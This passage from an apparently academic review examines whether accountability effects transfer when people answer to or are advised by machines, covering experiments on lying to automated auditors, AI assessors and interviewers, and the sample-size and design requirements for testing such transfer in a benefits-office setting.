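Protte and Mir Djawadi let a machine check reports and punish lies, a power the automated voice had lacked. In private, 170 students each drew a numbered card, then reported the number. One winner per session would receive €15 times the reported number, up to €90, unless an auditor caught and punished a lie. The auditor was more likely to check higher reports and to penalize bigger lies. It was either the experimenter or a program following the same rules, and only some students knew those rules. Almost every card was a 2, so lies were easy to identify afterwards.

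| Auditor | Students knew the rules | Average report | Share who lied | Average size of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | 3.06 | 48% | 2.26 |
| Machine | Yes | 3.17 | 49% | 2.40 |
| Person | No | 3.21 | 40% | 3.06 |
| Machine | No | 4.16 | 58% | 3.73 |

When students knew the rules, they told lies of about the same size whether the auditor was a person or a machine (d = −0.12). When the rules were secret, those who lied told bigger lies to the machine (d = −0.75), and almost half of the students facing it claimed a 6, the highest number possible.

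The comparison of lie sizes is unreliable because, when the rules were secret, it covers only 17 people who lied to the person and 22 who lied to the machine. Whether the auditor was a person or a machine may also have affected who decided to lie. The average report includes everyone, so it avoids the second problem, and it follows the same pattern.

So a machine that can punish people seems able to change their behavior even if they don't respect it, provided they know how it works. If the officer knows that the program will cut her bonus for any refusal where she didn't compare the dates of birth, she will probably compare them. But she would be doing it to avoid a penalty, and nothing would push her to look for problems that the program doesn't check for.

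More surprisingly, hiding the auditor's rules made lying worse in this experiment. Between people, not knowing the audience's views encourages self-critical thought, so an agency might expect the same benefit from hiding how its program grades. The two situations aren't equivalent, because the students didn't know how the auditor would check them, whereas Tetlock's subjects didn't know what their listener believed. Still, the agency has no evidence from a machine audience that secrecy would help.

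### Tracking and management by algorithm

Employees may accept being observed by a machine because they care less about what it concludes. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, report five experiments in which people were more willing to have their behavior tracked by an algorithm alone than by people. They expected to feel freer because they worried less about negative judgment. This was true whatever purpose the employer gave for the tracking. However, Protte and Mir Djawadi cite a 2024 study by Schlund and Zitek in which people viewed algorithmic surveillance more negatively than human surveillance.

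Willingness to be tracked is an attitude, and people who accept tracking may still work harder because of it. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) comes closer to actual work, with 382 people performing production tasks in the video game Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination of the two. The AI gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer, apparently because they reacted less emotionally to its evaluations than to a person's.

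A worker who isn't bothered by a bad rating from a machine has less reason to dread the next one. That counts against using machines to hold people accountable, although these workers stayed motivated. It could also make people more candid. Raveendhran and Fast cite research in which people disclosed more sensitive information when they believed the interviewer was automated. An officer who skipped a check might admit it to a program even if she would try to justify herself to her supervisor, though nobody in these studies had such a mistake to admit.

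### Presenting oneself to an AI assessor

The best evidence that a machine can act as an audience comes from job and college applications. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse report 12 studies with 13,342 people in total. They argue that people believe AI values analytical qualities more than intuition and emotion, and present themselves accordingly.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Some read that an AI would assess them, and others read that a person would. On 7-point scales, those expecting the AI said they would approach the task more analytically (6.00 compared with 5.59, d = 0.44) and less intuitively (4.20 compared with 4.82, d = −0.43).

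Another study included people who expected no assessment. They rated how analytical their approach was at 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Both kinds of assessor changed how people described themselves, but the AI had a larger effect. With a pass mark of 6, 27% of participants would have been selected by an AI assessor but not by a human one.

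People also emphasized their analytical qualities more for an algorithm than for a person when something was at stake. To apply to join a pool of research participants, 1,789 people ranked eight qualities, four of them analytical, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to 10 if they take the top four places and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person. The effect is small (r = 0.11, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship).

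Goergen and colleagues also tested why this happens by changing what applicants believed about the algorithm. Applicants asked to write down how their expectations of it might be wrong presented themselves much as they would to a person. Those asked to write down why it might be able to focus on emotion and intuition presented themselves as slightly less analytical than applicants assessed by a person.

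Changing people's guess about the machine therefore changed their behavior, as a theory of conforming to an audience predicts. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than any of the studies of automated aids provides. But the human assessors in these experiments had no stated preferences. An assessor described as a strict engineer might have had at least as large an effect as the algorithm, so the studies don't show whether people conform to machines as strongly as to people with equally clear views.

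They also provide no evidence that answering to a machine makes people think harder. In exploratory results, people who expected an AI assessor said they would put in less effort and give less weight to ethical and social considerations than people who expected a human one. If the benefits officer believes that the grading program rewards figures and rules, she may write a page about the rent records and leave out that the landlord had a reason to lie, which might raise her grade even as her decisions got worse.

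### AI interviewers in real hiring

Employers now use AI to interview applicants on a large scale. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice of the two. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly.

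The machine asked the questions, but human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision. Applicants were therefore still answering to people, and the experiment does not show that they would answer to a machine as well. The improvement may also have come from better questions rather than from applicants trying harder. The experiment does suggest that a machine can collect someone's account without making it worse, which would be useful to an agency whose supervisors have no time to question officers themselves.

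Aka and Palikot (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two field experiments on a recruitment platform. Candidates whom recruiters had shortlisted with the help of an AI interview passed the final human interview more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment (standard error 8.5) and 20 in the other (standard error 11.8). Both estimates are imprecise. About 75% of the people invited to the AI interview didn't complete it. According to Aka and Palikot, whether people completed it depended more on their motivation to find a job than on how well they were likely to perform. That doesn't rule out a dislike of talking to a machine. The experiments compared the AI interview with résumé screening, so they can't show how many people would have skipped an interview with a person.

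### What citizens think is legitimate

In the experiment reported in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (2025), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, AI was one of the parties that had to give an account. According to the abstract, citizens see humans as more legitimate "account holders" than AI systems, but that term normally means the party that receives an account. The finding therefore doesn't show whether people accept AI as an audience.

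In the experiment, 978 people in China imagined that an AI system calculated their welfare payment and staff confirmed it. Either the AI, its developers or the officials who operated it had to explain mistakes, and either political leaders, experts or citizens oversaw them. Each participant judged three of the nine possible combinations. Wang and colleagues measured perceived legitimacy by asking participants to rate, on 7-point scales, how fair the arrangement was and how much they trusted and accepted it.

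Participants trusted the arrangement slightly more when humans had to explain mistakes than when the AI did, by about 0.10 points (d = 0.03). They preferred officials to developers by 0.30 points (d = 0.15). As overseers, citizens scored 0.12 points higher than political leaders and 0.18 higher than experts. All these effects are small, and no AI received the explanation in any of the nine combinations. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats*, which reports three survey experiments with 1,135 people in China, also concerns AI that gives accounts. It found that AI accountability matters most to perceived legitimacy when the AI's decisions bring losses to citizens.

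Even a survey that asked about AI as the audience couldn't show how the officer would behave, because people may not act on their opinion of whether monitoring is legitimate. A driver may think speed cameras exist only to raise money and still slow down for them, and an employee may think it fair for a program to grade her reports but ignore the grades. Legitimacy could matter indirectly, since Tetlock thinks accountability helps when people respect their audience, but then the relevant opinion of the program would be the officer's, not the public's.

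### When a person may read the record later

In most offices, someone could open the program's records. If the officer is sure that her supervisor will read her reasons and grades, the findings about people answering to people should mostly apply, although the supervisor will have a more complete record than usual. Almog's experiments suggest that this fuller record could make her worry about how often she appears to agree with the program.

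A later human reader doesn't seem to cancel the machine's effect, however. In another of Goergen's studies, with about 2,300 people, some applicants learned that an AI would assess them in the early stages and a human would make the final decision. Their median sum of ranks for analytical qualities was 19, compared with 18 for applicants who expected only an AI and 20 for those who expected only a person, so they seem to have tried to please both. An officer in that position might write for the program first, because her supervisor may never see a file it has marked down.

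The coin-flipping experiment also suggests that having someone there while reporting matters more than knowing that someone will see the result afterwards. The experimenters knew every student's name and paid according to the reports, so students who used the form could expect a person to learn their results. They still cheated three times as much as students who called a person.

Participants in laboratory studies who supposedly answer to a machine usually know that researchers are collecting the data, so many of them probably feel that they have a human audience too. If so, the studies overstate how similar answering to a machine is to answering to a person.

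People who have to answer to a machine may want a human involved. The review of AI in recruitment describes two studies in which rejected applicants reacted better to an organization if a human manager reviewed the AI's decision. The benefits agency could do something similar by having supervisors read a random sample of files and discuss them with the officers. Random selection may not be enough, since having to justify randomly chosen judgments changed neither accuracy nor strategy in the two experiments described earlier. Officers would also soon learn how often supervisors read the files, and an officer who goes a year without a question may reasonably conclude that only the program reads them.

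## Experiments that would test the transfer

To test whether an accountability effect carries over to machines, researchers have to measure it with a human in a given role and with a machine in the same role, then compare the results. Nearly all the experiments on people and machines measured it only with the machine.

### A difference of differences

Suppose again that officers follow 40% of a junior colleague's wrong recommendations, and that expecting a supervisor's questions lowers this to 30%. A program then takes the colleague's place and makes the same recommendations. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

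| Source of the recommendations | Wrong ones followed, not accountable | Wrong ones followed, accountable | Effect of accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Program | 40% | 35% | −5 points |

The test of transfer is the difference between the two effects:

difference of differences = (35 − 40) − (30 − 40) = 5

Accountability prevented five fewer errors per 100 wrong recommendations when the recommendations came from the program than when they came from a person. This difference, which statisticians call an interaction, would be zero if accountability worked equally well with both.

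Different starting rates also complicate the comparison. Suppose unaccountable officers follow 40% of the colleague's wrong recommendations and 20% of the program's. If accountability lowers those rates to 30% and 15%, the drop is ten percentage points for the colleague and five for the program, but a quarter of the starting rate for both. Researchers should decide beforehand whether to compare percentage points or proportions, because otherwise they can choose whichever gives the answer they like.

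A significant effect in an old experiment with people and none in a new one with an AI aren't enough to conclude that the effect doesn't carry over. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. Suppose one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth, and researchers usually call an estimate significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. So 25 is significant and 10 is not, but the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

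Comparing the significance levels of two effects, instead of testing the difference between them, is a common mistake. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) identified 157 articles in leading journals in which researchers had occasion to compare two effects. The mistake appeared at least once in 79 of them.

The shortcut could be misleading in the house-value experiment. If the accuracy rates are ignored, applying for a loan raised the weight on the algorithm's advice by 0.12 and the weight on the agent's by 0.06. Based on the averages and spreads that Aghazadeh and colleagues report, both effects have a standard error of about 0.05, so only the first is significant. This doesn't show that accountability matters only when the adviser is a machine. The two effects differ by 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to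 0.19, so accountability could have had a slightly smaller effect with the algorithm than with the agent, or a much larger one.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) directly tested such a difference by varying both whether people had money at stake and whether they got AI advice. Stakes made people's answers more accurate only when they had the advice, and the effect of stakes differed significantly between the two conditions. A test of transfer would use the same design but replace the no-advice condition with advice from a human.

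### The basic experiment

In the simplest test of a machine adviser, participants would play benefits officers and decide 40 claims, each with a file of documents and a recommendation to pay or refuse. Ten of the recommendations would be wrong, and participants could find each mistake by comparing two documents. Half of the participants would learn that a trained colleague had made the recommendations, and half that a program had. A random half of each group would also learn, before seeing any files, that a supervisor would interview them about their decisions, which makes four groups, or cells, in total.

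Ten wrong recommendations per person are better than five because they reduce the influence of luck. If everyone had a 40% chance of following each wrong recommendation, luck alone would give people's scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points with five recommendations and about 15 with ten.

The recommendations should be identical whether they are attributed to a person or a program. The easiest way to arrange this is to write them and lie about the source, but some laboratories forbid deception, and participants may see through it. Researchers could avoid lying by having a person and a program assess a pool of claims and using only those on which they agreed, but finding ten claims on which both made the same mistake might take a very large pool. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* took real advice from a national cybersecurity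 agency and altered some of it, because participants who saw only good advice would have learned to agree with it.

Experiments that compare human and AI advisers need to account for which one people expect to be better, even when the advice is identical. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave people the same advice labelled as coming from either a person or an AI, and told everyone that it was 80% accurate. People dating paintings still changed their answers more often when the advice supposedly came from an AI, while people looking for sarcasm in online comments changed theirs more often when it supposedly came from a person. This matched their expectations, as about two-thirds thought an AI would beat the average person at dating paintings, and 80% thought a person would do better at spotting sarcasm.

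Researchers should first ask people outside the experiment how well a colleague and a program would do various tasks, and choose a task on which they expect both to do about equally well. A practice round with the right answers would let participants see that the adviser is right about three times in four. Before mentioning any interview, the researchers should also ask participants how accurate they expect the adviser to be, because accountability might itself change what they think of the adviser.

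Telling participants how accurate the adviser is could determine the result. In the house-value experiment, accountability raised reliance on the algorithm more than reliance on the agent only when people had no accuracy rate. A test that states the adviser's accuracy may therefore be weak evidence of how people treat a program whose accuracy they don't know.

*The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* also varied whether people knew the accuracy of human experts and algorithms, and included a third adviser that combined the two. A test of transfer could add a third label for a colleague who used the program, since a colleague who prepares claims in a real office may have consulted it first.

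*Algorithm Perception* acknowledges that its participants may have reacted to the label itself or to what it led them to assume about quality, transparency or accountability. In the benefits experiment, people might assume that a colleague is accountable for mistakes but nobody is accountable for the program's. The instructions could prevent this difference by naming the same person as accountable for bad recommendations under both labels.

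Everyone, including the control groups, should know that the researchers are recording and scoring their decisions under a code number. This would avoid the flaw in the control groups of the 2000 flight experiment and Wilkins's simulated hospital. Everyone should also have the same goal of deciding as many claims correctly as possible, which would address Parasuraman and Manzey's objection about goals. Participants who aren't accountable could expect an interview of the same length about the screen's layout.

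### Whether people believed the instructions

Aghazadeh and colleagues asked participants whether their adviser was a human or an algorithm, on a scale from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely an algorithm). The average was 6.29 among people with the algorithm and 2.76 among people with the human agent. People seem to have been less sure that the agent was human than that the algorithm was an algorithm. Participants today may doubt that an agent is human even more, because they know how easily an AI can write like a person.

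Testing the wording first could reduce such doubts. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), some participants read advice knowing only that a human or an AI was equally likely to have written it. The researchers told them this because they thought people would otherwise assume a human author. Participants also guessed who had written the advice. If people can tell the source of the benefits recommendations from the wording, the experimenters should rewrite them.

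The accountability instruction also needs a check, and a better one than Wilkins used. Researchers could ask participants how likely they thought an interview was and what they expected the interviewer to ask. They should ask after the last claim, because asking earlier might make the control groups expect an interview.

A short quiz before the experiment can catch misunderstandings. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used one to check participants' understanding, including whether they knew they could change their prediction after seeing an AI's advice. But researchers shouldn't drop people who understood an instruction but didn't believe it. If careful readers are more likely to doubt that the colleague exists, removing the doubters would leave fewer careful people in the groups with a colleague than in the groups with a program.

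### What to measure

An experiment that counted only the wrong recommendations people follow would make blanket suspicion look like good judgment. Suppose officers who are not held accountable follow 90% of the 30 right recommendations and 40% of the ten wrong ones. They decide 27 + 6 = 33 of the 40 claims correctly. If accountability only reduces the share of wrong recommendations they follow to 30%, they decide 27 + 7 = 34 correctly. If it also reduces the share of right recommendations they follow to 80%, they decide 24 + 7 = 31 correctly, even though they still follow only three wrong recommendations.

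The gap between the two percentages measures how well officers tell good advice from bad. It starts at 50 points, rises to 60 if they only get better at catching mistakes, and stays at 50 if they reject more good and bad advice alike.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, in which participants rejected the AI's advice 30.5% of the time and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. How the advice was presented affected how often participants followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect.

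Researchers have not settled on a standard way to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured this and found that they defined it in several different ways. The participants in 20 of the studies were novices, so it is also unclear how well the measures work with experienced staff.

Two common measures are how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right resist wrong advice. Both require a first answer before the advice appears. That is a problem for research on accountability, because people who have taken a position and expect to justify it tend to defend it. An accountable officer might reject good advice just because she has already typed "pay". It would be safer to show the recommendation together with the file in the main experiment,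 and to ask for a first answer only in a separate experiment.

If the adviser writes a paragraph instead of recommending "pay" or "refuse", its advice can be partly right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that this makes people's reliance on language models harder to measure. Researchers could split the text into separate statements, such as "the claimant owns a house", and score whether the officer accepts each one.

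Officers should also be able to ask for more evidence before deciding. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found that people with AI advice were less likely to withhold judgment. An experiment that offered only two choices would not reveal this overconfidence, or any tendency of accountable officers to put off difficult decisions.

To find out why accountability works, researchers would record which documents officers open and for how long. The program could occasionally display a question about a detail, such as the date on the rent record, to check that officers had read the documents.

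Measuring time and workload would show how much extra time and effort the benefit requires. An extra two minutes on each of 60 claims adds two hours to an officer's day. Wilkins did not measure speed, but suggests that accountable participants may have treated fewer of their own patients because they thought harder and reacted more slowly. Wilkins measured workload with a NASA questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. None of the six ratings differed significantly between the groups, but with only 20 people in each, the study was likely to detect only a large difference.

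With so many measures, some will probably differ by chance. If six independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The researchers should choose a main measure before they begin. They could use the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, as long as they always report it with the share of right recommendations that people reject.

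### How many people it takes

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is as large as they expect. At the usual 5% significance level, the expected effect then has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the other 0.84 keeps the chance that sampling error brings it below that threshold to 20%.

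It is convenient to measure effects in standard deviations (d). With n people in each group, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). In Wilkins's experiment, with 20 people per group, the smallest effect that could be detected reliably was therefore

2.8 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.89

This is a large effect. Wilkins found a difference of only about 0.31 in the total number of patients treated, which would take roughly 160 people per group to detect.

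A difference of differences involves four averages instead of two, so its standard error is √(4/n), or 2/√n. Suppose accountability has an effect of 0.5 when the adviser is a colleague and 0.25 when it is a program. This fits the invented results above if officers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, since the effects were ten and five points. The difference is 0.25, so

n = (2.8 × 2 ÷ 0.25)² ≈ 502 people per cell

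The experiment needs about 2,000 people in total, about 16 times the 126 needed to detect the effect of 0.5 with the colleague alone. This matches the rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023), which assumes that the difference between the two effects is half as large as the effect with the colleague.

If the effect disappeared completely with the program, the difference would be 0.5 and 126 people per cell would be enough. This fits a general rule from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that testing whether an effect goes away takes at least twice as many people per cell as finding it did. Detecting a partial reduction takes many more people.

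Small experiments are also likely to exaggerate the effects they detect. In Gelman's example, a study with 80% power to detect an average effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half as large. When the interaction does reach significance, the estimate is on average more than three times its true size.

Failing to find a difference would not show that accountability works equally well with people and machines. For that, researchers have to decide how small a difference is too small to matter, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. If they choose 0.2 standard deviations, the 90% confidence interval has to fall entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. For this to happen 80% of the time when the true difference is zero, the calculation uses 1.645 + 1.282 ≈ 2.93 in place of 2.8:

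n = (2.93 × 2 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 860 people per cell

| Aim | People per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an effect of 0.5 with one adviser | 63 | 126 |
| Detect that an effect of 0.5 disappears with the machine | 126 | 504 |
| Detect that it falls to 0.25 | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Show that the two effects are within 0.2 of each other | about 860 | about 3,440 |

A margin of 0.2 makes sense only if the effect between people is fairly large. If that effect were also 0.2, a machine that produced no accountability effect would count as equivalent. For an effect of 0.3, a margin of 0.15 would be more sensible but would require about 1,500 people per cell.

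Disbelief increases the required sample size further. If a fifth of the people in the colleague's groups think that a program made the recommendations, and behave accordingly, a true difference of 0.25 will appear as 0.20. Detecting it then takes about 780 people per cell instead of 500.

No experiment described so far both compares a human adviser with a machine and comes close to these numbers. The house-value experiment had about 100 people per cell when the accuracy conditions are combined, enough to detect a difference of about 0.55. The registered trial *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* has even smaller planned groups and lists no human adviser.

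Researchers would need far fewer participants if each person worked with both advisers, judging 40 claims from the colleague and 40 from the program. If people's scores with the two advisers correlate at 0.5, the experiment could detect the difference of 0.25 with about 500 people in total instead of 2,000. But participants might guess the purpose of the experiment, and accountable ones might treat both advisers alike to look consistent, which would make transfer appear more complete than it is. A sensible compromise would be to use only the first 40 claims for the main test and the rest as supporting evidence.

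### Varying the audience, the standard and the timing

To test a machine as the audience, researchers could ask people to write reasons for their decisions and tell them to expect questions from either a supervisor or a conversational AI. For each audience, one group would learn that it is strict about second incomes, another that it is lenient, and a third nothing about its views. These six groups, plus a seventh that expects no questions, would require 3,500 people at 500 per group.

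The experiment would test two accountability effects separately. Researchers would measure the pull of a known view as the difference in refusals between people who face a strict audience and people who face a lenient one. They would measure self-critical thought by checking whether people who don't know their audience's views give more complex reasons and make fewer errors than people with no audience. They would then compare the size of each effect with the supervisor and with the AI. Based on the studies of job and college applicants, the pull of a known view is the more likely of the two to carry over. In both conditions, the researchers should see only coded answers, so that they don't become a second audience.

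An experiment on process and outcome accountability would also need both kinds of adviser, because researchers haven't settled which kind of accountability works better between people. To make the comparison fair, all participants should expect an interview of the same length and get the same feedback on their decisions. The process groups would have to explain which documents they compared and why they believed them, while the outcome groups would answer for how many claims they got wrong. Participants should be able to catch some of the program's mistakes by comparing documents, but others should require judgment, such as deciding whether a landlord's letter is genuine. Process accountability might help people catch the first kind of mistake but do little for the second.

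Researchers could also vary when they announce the interview, telling some participants before they open the file, some after they have read it, and some after they have decided but can still change the decision. Between people, late announcements work less well than early ones. If a late announcement reduced errors with the program as much as an early one did, a different mechanism would probably be responsible.

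In a survey experiment with Dutch participants, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat found that people were more inclined to adopt an algorithm's advice when it matched their stereotypes. Their paper *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes a later experiment that randomly makes some people accountable before they decide, to test whether this reduces the bias. Adding a condition in which the same advice comes from a human would make the experiment a test of transfer.

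### Authority, subtasks and lasting effects

One of three gaps Wilkins lists in the research on accountability and automation is whether accountability works without an authority figure nearby. Wilkins's own experiment had no comparison group with such a figure present. A fuller experiment would compare three groups. One would get instructions from a researcher who stays in the room, and the other two would get written instructions that promise either an interview with an expert or a conversation with another participant. Tetlock's subjects thought more self-critically when they expected to explain themselves to another subject, so accountability between people doesn't seem to require an authority. If people working with a program showed the effect only while the researcher was in the room, obedience would explain it better than accountability.

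Research hasn't yet established whether accountability can direct people's effort to a particular part of a task. Wilkins gives the example of a complex drone, whose operator can't attend to navigation, reconnaissance and flight control at once. The 2000 flight experiment partly tested this, because its accountable groups answered for different things. But an agency would also want to know what happens to the parts of a task that people don't have to answer for. Researchers could make officers answer only for how they check income, and plant equal numbers of mistakes about income and about the household. If officers caught two more income mistakes and missed two more household mistakes, accountability would have moved their attention without increasing it. Comparing files already checked by the program with files already checked by a colleague would show whether people neglect the rest of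 the file more readily when a machine has checked it.

The final gap is how long the effects of accountability last. Wilkins's session took about 45 minutes. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, 401 people made financial predictions for 18 days outside the laboratory, with advice from a human or an algorithm. Researchers could add accountability to such a study. One group would expect questions and get them every few days, a second would expect questions that never came, and a control group would expect none. The second group matters most for the benefits office, where officers may hear a great deal about accountability but rarely have to explain anything. If that group became careless sooner with the algorithm than with the human adviser, full transfer in a single-session experiment could be a misleading guide to the following month.

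A longer study could also help address Wilkins's objection that mentioning an interview might affect people simply by putting the idea in their minds, which psychologists call priming. Wilkins cites memory research in which the influence of priming had weakened after four days, so an effect that was still as strong on day 18 would be harder to explain by priming.

### What different results would mean

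The table assumes that the machine is the adviser and that the main benefit of accountability is better checking. All effects are in standard deviations.

| Effect of accountability with a human | Effect with a machine | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Clear improvement | Clear improvement within 0.2 of the human effect, with more checking in both cases | Full transfer |
| Clear improvement | Clear improvement but significantly smaller or larger, with more checking in both cases | Partial transfer: the direction and mechanism carry over, but not the size |
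| Clear improvement through more checking | Fewer wrong recommendations followed, but more right ones rejected and no more checking | No transfer: a similar result for a different reason |
| Clear improvement | Within 0.2 of zero, and significantly smaller than the human effect | No transfer |
| Clear improvement | People follow more wrong recommendations | No transfer: the effect reverses |
| Clear improvement | Too imprecise to fit any of the rows above | Undecided |
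| No clear effect | Any result | No test of transfer, because there was no effect to carry over |

The final row covers the case where accountability has no effect with the colleague but a large effect with the program. That result would teach researchers something useful about programs, but it wouldn't show that a finding about people carries over. The house-value experiment belongs in this row when its accuracy conditions are combined, because accountability had no clear effect on how much people relied on the agent.

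The third row could also be hard to tell from the first. Officers might both open more documents and reject more correct recommendations, because the extra documents contain confusing details. Accountable people reading about Robert's tennis made a similar mistake with no machine involved. If officers did this with both advisers, a harmful effect of accountability would have carried over as well.

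### What a field trial adds

In the proposed laboratory experiment, nobody loses their home because of a mistake, and participants have used the program for an hour at most. They also find mistakes fairly often, since a quarter of the recommendations are wrong. A real program might be wrong once in 50 claims, and officers who hardly ever find a mistake may stop looking, even if they expect to be questioned about their decisions. A field trial would show whether accountability can keep them checking.

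An agency couldn't exempt a control group from all accountability, but it could randomly choose some teams for a new requirement, such as a weekly conversation in which the supervisor picks two decided claims and asks which documents the officer compared. This would test the effect of adding specific questions to ordinary accountability, which is the choice most agencies face.

It would be better to assign whole teams than individual officers, because colleagues talk to each other and an officer in the control group might start preparing for questions too. But members of a team tend to resemble each other, so each additional officer provides less information. If teams have ten members and 5% of the variation in scores lies between teams, the trial needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many officers as one that assigns them individually.

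To test transfer, the agency would also need recommendations from people. It could randomly assign each claim to either junior staff or the program for a recommendation, and tell the deciding officer which of them made it. Specialists who see neither the recommendation nor the decision would then review a random sample of claims to establish the right answers. Appeals couldn't replace this review, because they would miss wrong payments.

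Real recommendations, however, wouldn't be identical. Junior staff might overlook a document and the program might confuse two people with the same name, and one kind of mistake may be easier to catch. If the weekly questions helped more with junior staff's recommendations, the reason could be the kind of mistake rather than the kind of adviser. The agency could reduce this problem by planting a few identical mistakes in both sets of recommendations and stopping those decisions before they reach a claimant.
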